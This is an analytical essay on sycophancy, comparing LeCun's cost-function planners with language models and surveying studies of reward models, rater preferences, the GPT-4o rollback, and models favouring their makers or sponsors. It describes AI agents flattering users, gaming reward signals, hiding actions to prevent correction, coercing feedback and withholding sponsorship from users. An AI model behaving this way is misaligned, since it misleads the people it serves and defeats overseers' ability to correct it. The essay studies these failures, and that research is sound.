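Leventov also wrote a longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), named after the layered version of LeCun's world model. He proposes an "Altruism Controller", a module that tracks how much of a plan's appeal usually comes from social terms, such as people's happiness, and how much from self-interested ones, such as power and resources. If the self-interested share is unusually high for the context, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure itself. He would also add critic components that check whether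 plans show sound reasoning in fields such as ethics, psychology and the theory of knowledge. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail and that people disagree about these fields. Byrnes replied that he couldn't see what code to write for the extra components, even if only one person's opinion counted.

Even if the controller helped against power-seeking, it would miss flattery. A flattering plan gets its low cost from joy and praise, which are social terms, so the controller would not distinguish it from an altruistic plan. Leventov also raises the idea of giving the AI brain data so that it could infer more directly whether someone is unhappy. He is unsure whether that would be wise, and flattery is a reason for doubt. The manager is happy while he believes in his pump, so a more accurate reading of his happiness would only make the reassuring plan look more reliable.

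### Rewards that users adjust

Byrnes was guessing at what LeCun meant, but Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, explicitly propose a reward that human feedback adjusts. David Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Like LeCun's agents, the agents they foresee could plan with a world model. That model might predict future dialogue with the user, which an agent needs to do to plan flattery.

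Silver and Sutton also object to ratings, because an expert usually judges an agent's action before its consequences are known. They call this prejudgement, and argue that an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. A health assistant might earn reward from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, by reporting whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts. By this standard, the manager's 0.4 and 0.8 are prejudgements, because he gives them before the bearing has held or failed.

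Waiting for the consequences helps most when the person can judge them. Someone who has eaten a cake knows best whether it tasted good. The manager is not an expert on bearings, so if the pump runs for two more months, he will think during that time that the reassurance was correct. Silver and Sutton's long list of possible signals also includes likes, visits and sales, which are all events in the world that flattery can increase.

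A single fixed signal wouldn't suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system then fine-tunes the network based on the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization at two levels, where the agent optimizes grounded signals at the lower level and the system optimizes user feedback at the upper level by changing how it selects and combines those signals. They add in a footnote that one may also view the human feedback as a single reward that forms the agent's overall objective.

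In LeCun's architecture, this would mean letting the user's satisfaction train the configurator. Meta AI's preview also leaves open how the configurator is trained, so approval could shape the configurator even if a designer had written every cost term by hand.

Suppose the cost function of the agent at the plant has just two terms, breakdown risk and lost production, and the agent calculates both from instrument readings. Stopping the pump for repair scores 0.1 for risk and 0.6 for lost production. Letting it run scores 0.7 and 0.1. With both weights at 1, the total cost is 0.7 for stopping and 0.8 for running, so the agent recommends the repair. Advice like this annoys the manager, and over time his feedback lowers the weight on risk to 0.6 and raises the weight on production to 1.2. The total cost is then 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.78 for stopping and 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54 for running, so the agent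 recommends letting the pump run.

A manager may give a risk little weight because he understands and accepts it, which he is entitled to do, or because he wrongly believes there is no fault. His satisfaction scores look the same in both cases, so a system learning from them can't distinguish his preference from a factual mistake.

Silver and Sutton regard feedback as a safety feature because an agent could recognize that its behaviour was causing concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change course. Their example is the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up all of the Earth's resources. They argue that signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward function long before that, although they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. The argument works best for harms that people notice and dislike. Successful flattery causes no distress, so the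 feedback would be positive and would change the reward function to favour flattery more.

Byrnes (2025) replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent can game any of these signals. If steps on a wearable tracker earn reward, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If a Spanish exam determines the reward, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. If the reward includes human feedback, the agent can force people to give good feedback or exploit the way the system records it. Silver had said on a podcast that an AI meant to support human well-being could respond to people's distress and happiness signals, though he stressed that he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes answered that the agent could raise its score by forcing people to give happier signals, or by altering people so that they do.

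The two-level scheme doesn't reassure him. He pictures two buttons marked "good" and "bad", and a small learning system that uses them to set the weights on perhaps 100 signals. He argues that if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every possible set of weights, no way of choosing among them can help. He also doubts that the footnote describes quite the same scheme. If human feedback is the single reward, his objection about gaming feedback applies directly.

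The difference between these two readings matters more for sycophancy than Byrnes allows. When feedback is the overall objective, the agent can gain by pleasing the user in any plan it makes. With two levels, each plan still has to do well on what instruments measure, and the user's mistakes affect plans more slowly, through the weights. The agent at the plant first recommended the repair and changed its advice only after the manager's feedback had shifted the weights. Someone who compared the weights month by month could have noticed the shift.

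Byrnes also disputes that people can keep correcting a reward by trial and error. He accepts that engineers do this successfully now, by watching an agent, switching it off and changing the reward, and he expects the method to work for some time. But he thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Keeping the user content would be an easy way to prevent correction, as reassuring its supervisor was for the warehouse robot.

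Unlike LeCun, Byrnes sees imitation as an advantage of language models. He thinks today's models mostly behave decently mainly because they pick up human habits by imitating human text. A planner trained only on consequences would lack those habits, so it would tell the manager an unwelcome truth only if doing so lowered its cost. Byrnes believes there is probably a reward function that would make a planner care about people, as most humans do, but he says nobody has found it yet.

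Many of his examples involve force. Silver and Sutton's defenders can reasonably answer that an agent in early training is too weak to force anyone to press a button, and that people would give it low ratings for trying, so it might learn not to. But even a weak agent can flatter people, and they would probably rate it more highly for doing so.

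## Goals set by an operator

An operator can direct an agent without rating anything. For example, the owner of a chemical plant might tell an agent to keep a tank below 80 degrees, and the agent's cost would rise whenever the tank got hotter than that. LeCun's 2022 paper allows such orders, because the configurator sets up the cost for each task and the possible intrinsic drives include "fulfilling a particular program". The agent will try to do what the owner asked, but whether it also flatters him depends on what the cost measures.

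At least three costs could pass for "keep the tank below 80 degrees". Let T be the temperature at the hottest point in the tank, R the reading on the owner's control panel, and S his satisfaction with the agent's reports, from 0 to 1. The cost could be any of these:

C = max(0, T − 80)

C = max(0, R − 80)

C = 1 − S

Suppose the liquid is at 86 degrees at the bottom and 78 at the top, and the agent reports both figures. The belief-changing test compares two versions of the owner. One is sure that the bottom stays cool, so he had the panel's only probe fitted at the top. The other suspects the bottom and had the probe fitted there. With invented satisfaction scores of 0.3 and 0.9 for the same report, the costs are:

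| What the cost refers to | Owner trusts the bottom | Owner suspects the bottom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The panel reading | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| The owner's satisfaction | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Only the first cost passes. The second fails because the probe's position depended on the owner's belief. If an engineer had set the position beforehand, the reading would no longer depend on the owner's opinion, but the cost would still fail when the tester varied what the owner sees. An agent could lower the cost by blowing cold air on the probe.

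A cost on the tank's temperature can differ from a cost on the probe's reading, even though the agent knows the tank only through sensors. In LeCun's design, the cost depends on a state that the perception module estimates, and that estimate can draw on pressure, flow and heating power as well as the probe. A good world model would predict that cold air lowers the probe's reading without cooling the tank. But if the agent learned what "tank temperature" means from that probe alone, it can't distinguish the temperature from the reading, and a cost on the temperature is no better than a cost on the reading.

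### The case for obedience

An agent with the first cost function obeys its owner without flattering them. Its defenders can also argue that an operator should get obedience, because an agent that second-guessed its instructions would be harder to predict, and responsibility for its actions would be harder to assign. If an instruction turns out badly, the person who gave it can change it.

LeCun makes a similar argument about the agents that companies already use. In an October 2026 interview, Forlini asked him about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he replied. He blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called the incidents "totally preventable".

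He was talking about language-model agents and containment, not about flattery or his own architecture. The remark is also hard to reconcile with his February statement that language models have no objectives, unless "asked" only means that somebody typed in a task. Bengio thinks recent incidents involved goals that nobody specified.

Even if LeCun is right about those agents, obedience doesn't show whether an agent is sycophantic, because an agent with any of the three costs obeys by minimizing that cost. This includes the agent that cools the probe. An owner who makes his own satisfaction the goal has asked for flattery, even if he doesn't realize it.

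### How a task could drift towards satisfaction

Few owners would deliberately choose the third cost, but they might drift into something close to it. The following argument is theoretical, since nobody has observed this drift in an objective-driven agent.

It starts with ordinary language. The owner says, "Don't let the tank overheat, and don't bother me with trifles." Nobody can write a formula in advance for every such sentence, so the agent needs a learned translator that turns instructions into costs. (The robot planners that work from a photograph of the finished state avoid this step, but a photograph can't express "trifles".)

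The translator will make mistakes, and its developer needs a way to find them. No sensor can measure whether the owner meant 80 degrees at the hottest point or on average, and the easiest signal to collect is the owner's complaints.

Suppose the translator makes 100 mistakes, 50 too strict and 50 too lax. Each strict mistake sets off a needless alarm, and the owner complains about 40 of them. He discovers a lax mistake only if a batch spoils, and he complains about 10. The translator was not biased in either direction at first, but 40 of the 50 resulting corrections make it laxer. The cost function now depends partly on which mistakes the owner notices.

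The owner's corrections also depend on what he believes. An owner who is sure that his tank is fine will call even a correct alarm needless. After a year of corrections, the agents for two identical tanks could have different cost functions because the owners had different opinions.

Finally, the company that supplies the agent adjusts the configurator's weights and tracks which customers renew their contracts. If customers whose plants have fewer alarms renew more often, the company keeps the weights that produce fewer alarms. Customer satisfaction then determines the weights, as the manager's satisfaction did in the pump example.

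This could stop at several points. A plant owner pays for a spoiled batch, so his complaints will follow the facts to some extent. The supplier can check complaints against sensor logs before it corrects anything. Process control engineers can skip the translator and specify the 80 degrees themselves. The argument is therefore more convincing for an office assistant that gets vague instructions than for a tank controller.

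### Language models that favour their makers

Language models sometimes defer to their makers when nobody has told them to. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. When asked to say in one word whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The question hadn't mentioned him. Grok's displayed reasoning, which Fast Company Middle East quoted, included the line "Currently looking at his views to see if they guide the answer."

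The programmer Willison (2025), who reproduced the behaviour, thought there was a good chance that xAI hadn't intended it. A few days later xAI gave an explanation, which Willison also published. It said that when a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but that it was xAI's model, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) that told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

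xAI had an interest in calling this an accident, but a controlled study supports the mechanism it described. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, made use of the fact that some models don't know which model they are when a programmer reaches them directly, without the usual system prompt. The researchers could therefore assign them an identity. They gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and had it put one of two company names next to each. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, its choices favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time. When they told it that it was the rival model, the figure fell to 10%.

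Lehr and colleagues also asked the models for advice on hiring a manager, buying security software and using a medical chatbot. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models rated the option linked to their assigned identity significantly higher. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced them.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for the same favouritism in how models discuss the news. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 news stories damaging to those companies, and had other models grade how favourable each answer was. Their measure of partiality adjusts for each model's general tone and for how bad each story is. It would be 1 if a company's models always gave favourable answers about their maker and unfavourable ones about every other company, and 0 if they treated all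 the companies alike. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear effect.

The experiment doesn't reveal the cause. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train its models to protect it, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by including employees' writing in the training data. A model might also learn to protect its maker in order to protect itself. At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial, which could mean that developers are fixing the problem or that newer models are better at recognizing a test.

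The favouritism can be hard to spot in a single answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user ask for research papers that would help in choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting in 50% of its answers when the better-paid offer came from Anthropic, its maker, but in only 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic and might leave. Citing that paper is reasonable in either case, so the bias becomes visible only when many answers are compared. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google.

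The studies' findings conflict for some companies and depend on the task. Together they are good evidence that a language model can favour its maker without being told to, but they don't show that every model does.

### What this means for an agent with a cost module

This has little bearing on the tank controller. If it handles only temperatures and valve settings, it has no information about who owns the tank or what he thinks. It also hasn't learned from human conversation, which is where language models pick up their response to rank, according to a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*. And an engineer can read a hand-written cost function to see whether it mentions the owner, whereas Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect a bias.

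The evidence matters more if part of the agent is a language model, as the translator might be. A translator given a vague instruction is in a similar position to Grok when a user asked for its opinion. The words don't determine an answer, but the translator may have information about who the operator is and what he has said before. If it uses his known views to interpret the instruction, those views become part of the cost function before the planner considers any actions.

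A language model could also serve as a critic that compares plans. Betley and colleagues tested something similar in another experiment, in which they gave coding agents four answers to each question, all from one model, and labelled them at random as the work of different models. On a set of mathematical questions, Anthropic's agent picked the answer labelled as Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labelled as GPT-4o 26% of the time. An unbiased judge would have picked each label 25% of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured GPT-4o's label on a set of general questions but not on the mathematical ones.

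On the general questions, the bias disappeared in both agents when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers, without the labels. A developer could likewise hide the operator's name from the translator or critic. Hiding his opinions would be harder, because he may well include them in the instruction.

### When the operator and the user want different things

An agent might mislead its operator, but in a commercial service it may instead serve the operator well and mislead the user.

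In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as assistants for a flight-booking company. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that they favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Given a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative, the researchers found no false statements about either flight, but on average the models did not mention the sponsorship 65% of the time.

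To describe the models' choices, Wu and colleagues fitted a weighted sum that resembles LeCun's cost with the sign reversed:

U(agent) = β × U(user) + γ × U(company)

The user's utility falls as the price rises, and it falls faster for a poorer user. The company's utility rises with the commission. The researchers had to estimate the weights β and γ from many trials. In an objective-driven agent, the corresponding weights would be numbers in the configurator, and an auditor with access could read them.

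The operator could also change these goals easily. Suppose one flight costs $300 and pays no commission, while another costs $550 and pays $55. If the agent minimizes a cost function equal to the price minus the commission, the flights score 300 and 495, and it recommends the cheaper one. If the operator makes the commission count five times as much, they score 300 and 275, and the agent recommends the more expensive one.

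Users can partly counteract an operator's influence on a chatbot. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tests four short prompts that a user might add to a request. The best of them cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero on two from OpenAI. This works because the chatbot receives both the operator's suggestion and the user's request as text. In LeCun's design, the operator's wishes would be in the cost function, while the user's words would be part of what the agent observes, so a clever request might not change the agent's goal.

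The booking company's cost could pass the belief-changing test, because once the sale is fixed, nobody's opinion changes the amount of the commission. In that respect the goal is as factual as the 80-degree limit. But the company earns the commission only if the user buys the flight, and he is more likely to buy it if he doesn't know about the cheaper one. If the world model can predict this, the planner will find that the lowest-cost plan is not to tell him.

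Sally Hubbard, in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, argues that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation. The second option would require disclosure to be a strict constraint on this agent, because a large enough commission could outweigh a weighted term.

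## Whether ratings or language-model training make models sycophantic

Language models learn first from text that people wrote and later, in preference tuning, from ratings. Either kind of training could make them sycophantic. If ratings are the cause, a planner whose cost function is learned from ratings would be sycophantic too. If the cause is imitating text, as LeCun believes, a planner that doesn't imitate text could avoid sycophancy even with such a cost function. There is evidence for both explanations, but only some of it applies to planners.

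### What raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known case against ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset for which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the raters' choices from the features:

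P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of that feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much the feature influences raters, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest features. But no single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

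*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. This separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong, which the 2023 analysis did not do. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

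Some of this preference is desirable. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, as it should be if raters like accurate answers. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So not all raters reward flattery, and how a developer recruits and instructs them seems to matter a great deal. The owner of a household robot is probably most like a Chatbot Arena voter, since she would be rating work done for herself.

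Replacing human raters with an AI grader doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement. They trained a small Llama model on an AI grader's grades, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points less often when the grading instructions played those values down.

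### What reward models learn from them

A reward model could in principle average out the raters' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues tested the one that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they had the reward model compare answers that endorsed the misconception with answers that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers chose each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, while a person simply wrote the correction. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time.

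Sharma and colleagues also had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 ordinary answers. As the number of answers grew, two kinds of sycophancy became rarer: giving a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, and repeating a user's mistake. Both became even rarer when the researchers put a request for truthful answers in front of everything the reward model scored. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more closely to what they hoped to hear. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the reward model can't have been the only cause.

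Newer reward models still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another* on questions with known answers, keeping only those where the reward model scored the right answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user and checked whether the suggested answer now scored highest.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
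|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures would be 0% and 100%. DeBERTa is an older model, but the other four are close to the best publicly available, and Skywork-Llama-8B led a standard ranking at the time. Each reward model had just got the same questions right, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain these failures.

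Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy by finding the direction in the network's internal activity that goes with agreement and deleting it. The same method worked fairly well on biases about answer length and hedging, but it failed on agreement because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or doing some other damage. A developer who trains a critic on ratings should therefore not count on removing the sycophancy afterwards.

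The bias against hedging also matters for honest advice. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. An agent whose sensors left it unsure about a pump would be penalized for saying so.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

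OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to putting too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

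It was enough for the thumbs data to gain influence at the expense of a signal that discouraged flattery, even if nobody rewarded flattery on purpose. Similarly, the café robot pushed through the crowd when one weight in its cost went up. The same could happen in any cost that adds a term learned from ratings to other terms.

The episode is weaker evidence about cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

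According to OpenAI's account, a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and the users who tried the update in advance liked it, so the company released it. User approval had influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. An operator who judges an agent by customer satisfaction would also risk missing sycophancy, whatever the agent's architecture.

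### When a learned score makes agreement grow

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which tuning on a learned score increases agreement with a false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference tuning that uses a reward model.

Suppose the plant manager who is sure of his pump asks a chatbot about it.

1. Before tuning, the chatbot reassures him with probability p and corrects him with probability 1 − p. This untuned chatbot is the base policy. Let p be 0.3.
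2. Tuning favours high scores but penalizes moving far from the base policy. The ideal result multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the tuning, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Before rescaling, the reassuring answers now have a total of p × m₁, where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over reassuring answers. The correcting answers have (1 − p) × m₀, where m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. Both averages count each answer in proportion to how often the base policy gives it.
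4. The new probability of reassurance is p′ = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀), which is higher than p exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.
5. If β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr. The condition then becomes a comparison of plain averages: agreement grows when agreeing answers have the higher average score.

In an invented example, every reassuring answer scores 1 and every correcting answer scores 0.6. The chance of reassurance then rises from 30% to 39% when β is 1, and to 76% when β is 5. Bradley–Terry training produces a score gap of 0.4 when raters pick the reassuring answer 60% of the time.

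The plain averages are reliable only when tuning is weak (low β). At high β, a few answers with extreme scores dominate m₁ or m₀ and can reverse the result.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the gap to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is very crass. They then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so gentle tuning would make the model slightly less agreeable.

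They conjecture that the gap is widest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since that person may share the misconception. Nobody has tested this directly. The large difference for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with the conjecture, although the dataset's overall difference is no larger than hh-rlhf's. If the conjecture is right, agents that learn from their own users are more likely to become sycophantic than agents that learn from hired raters.

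#### The experiments

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models meet the condition. They took questions to which a user had added a misleading hint or an objection, and for each one generated 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so the accurate answers scored higher on the majority.

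The figure is approximate for another reason, which is that the instructions to agree may also have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the researchers did not control for this. Not every question contained a mistake, either. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and guesses blue.

In the second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction directly. They divided the questions by whether the gap was positive or negative, sampled answers from a different language model, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As they sampled more answers, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on questions with a positive gap and less often on questions with a negative one. This is good evidence that the gap causes the change, because the same reward model and language model produced opposite results on the two sets of questions.

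#### The agreement penalty

The derivation also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

r_corrected = r − λA

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. The smallest λ that prevents tuning from increasing agreement is (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no greater than m₀. In the pump example, this λ is 0.4, which equals the gap in scores, and the chance of reassurance stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies no more agreeable than the base policy, the one tuned with this λ is closest to what ordinary tuning would have produced. They did not train a model this way.

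The penalty only stops the tuning from making a chatbot more sycophantic, so one that was already sycophantic stays that way. It also requires a detector for agreement, including implied agreement, and a way to know that the belief is false. For a planner, the equivalent is an extra cost on plans that endorse a false belief, large enough to outweigh the listener's displeasure at the truth. The agent at the plant could tell from vibration readings that the manager was wrong, but an agent advising someone on whether to leave a job usually couldn't tell whether that person's belief was false.

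### When the habit appears in training

If ratings were the main cause, sycophancy should jump when preference tuning begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. The models first learned from large amounts of text (pretraining), then learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then went through preference tuning. Two also had a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

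The researchers used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user disputes it. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with the opinions of a user who has introduced himself; a score of 50% would be even-handed. ELEPHANT measures flattery in personal advice, such as validating someone who behaved badly. All figures are percentages, and higher figures mean more sycophancy.

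| Test | Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
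| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Fine-tuning on example answers raised it far more on the opinion and advice tests. The largest increase late in training, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came from a stage that used checkable answers and no raters.

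These results are strong evidence against the idea that sycophancy begins with preference tuning. They are much weaker evidence that human ratings are harmless, because machines generated the preference data for at least two of the models, according to a separate study of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Earlier ratings may also have influenced the example answers, since preference-tuned models wrote many of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace that influence.

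The sycophancy scores also had little room left to rise. By the formula for p′, a gap in the learned score that lifts agreement from 30% to 39% would lift it only from 92% to about 94.5%. A small increase late in training can therefore result from a substantial bias in the learned score. The limited room to rise can't explain the cases in which preference tuning lowered sycophancy, as it did for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 on SycEval.

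### Two habits with different origins

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that studies disagree partly because they measure different things. They tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions, and measured separately how much a claim sways a model and how firmly the model held its answer.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and a wrong alternative 10%. Its lead is ln(80/10), or about 2.1. The user says "I think the answer is B", naming the wrong alternative, and the probabilities become 60% and 30%. The lead is now ln(60/30), or about 0.7, so the user's claim has reduced it by 1.4 without changing the model's answer. The same reduction would have changed the answer of a model that started with a lead of 1. A model that seldom changes its answer may therefore just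 start with large leads, and not be especially good at weighing claims.

Measured by the push, every model already deferred to claims in the question straight after pretraining, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a poor record. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between claims on four sets of questions, for each pretrained model and the released model built from it. Both models gave more weight to the same claim in 196 of 200 cases. Later training often made the differences larger but rarely reversed them.

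Giving in during a conversation was different. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. This tendency was already present after fine-tuning on example answers. Preference tuning then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

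The stage-by-stage results still conflict for OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the model dropped correct answers under pressure 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference tuning. Yang and colleagues had found that preference tuning caused a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval. Differences between the tests could explain this. Blank and colleagues used short factual questions and brief objections such as "Are you sure?", whereas SycEval's rebuttals escalate to arguments and citations, and OLMo 3 was already giving in to those 60% of the time. Both groups found that Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic after preference tuning.

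Blank and colleagues also looked for flattery in OLMo 3's preference data and found almost none. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. The sycophancy came from the models that had written the answers. For half of the data, the developers had a large model write every preferred answer and a very small one write every rejected answer, expecting OLMo 3 to learn from the difference in quality. The large model also gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo 3's rate to 35%, and swapping the labels cut it to 0.6%, so the tuned model had learned sycophancy from examples that didn't display it.

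### What would carry over to a planner

The measurements of raters and reward models apply most directly to learned cost functions, because they test the learned score rather than a model trained on it. If a reward model favors answers that agree with a wrong user 24% or 58% of the time, reversing the sign of its score gives a cost function with the same bias. The main uncertainty is that these raters judged written answers. People who rate a robot's work may see the whole result, such as a cube on its mark, or only part of it, such as the tidy side of a patched roof.

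The findings about pretraining and fine-tuning depend on the model imitating text. In human writing, the answer that follows a professor's claim often agrees with it, so a model that continues text will tend to agree too. A world model trained on conversations might learn the same pattern, but a planner would use it to predict what people will say, while the cost function would determine what the agent says. LeCun is probably right, then, that a planner without a language model would lack these sycophantic habits, though his own plan for dialogue includes a language model.

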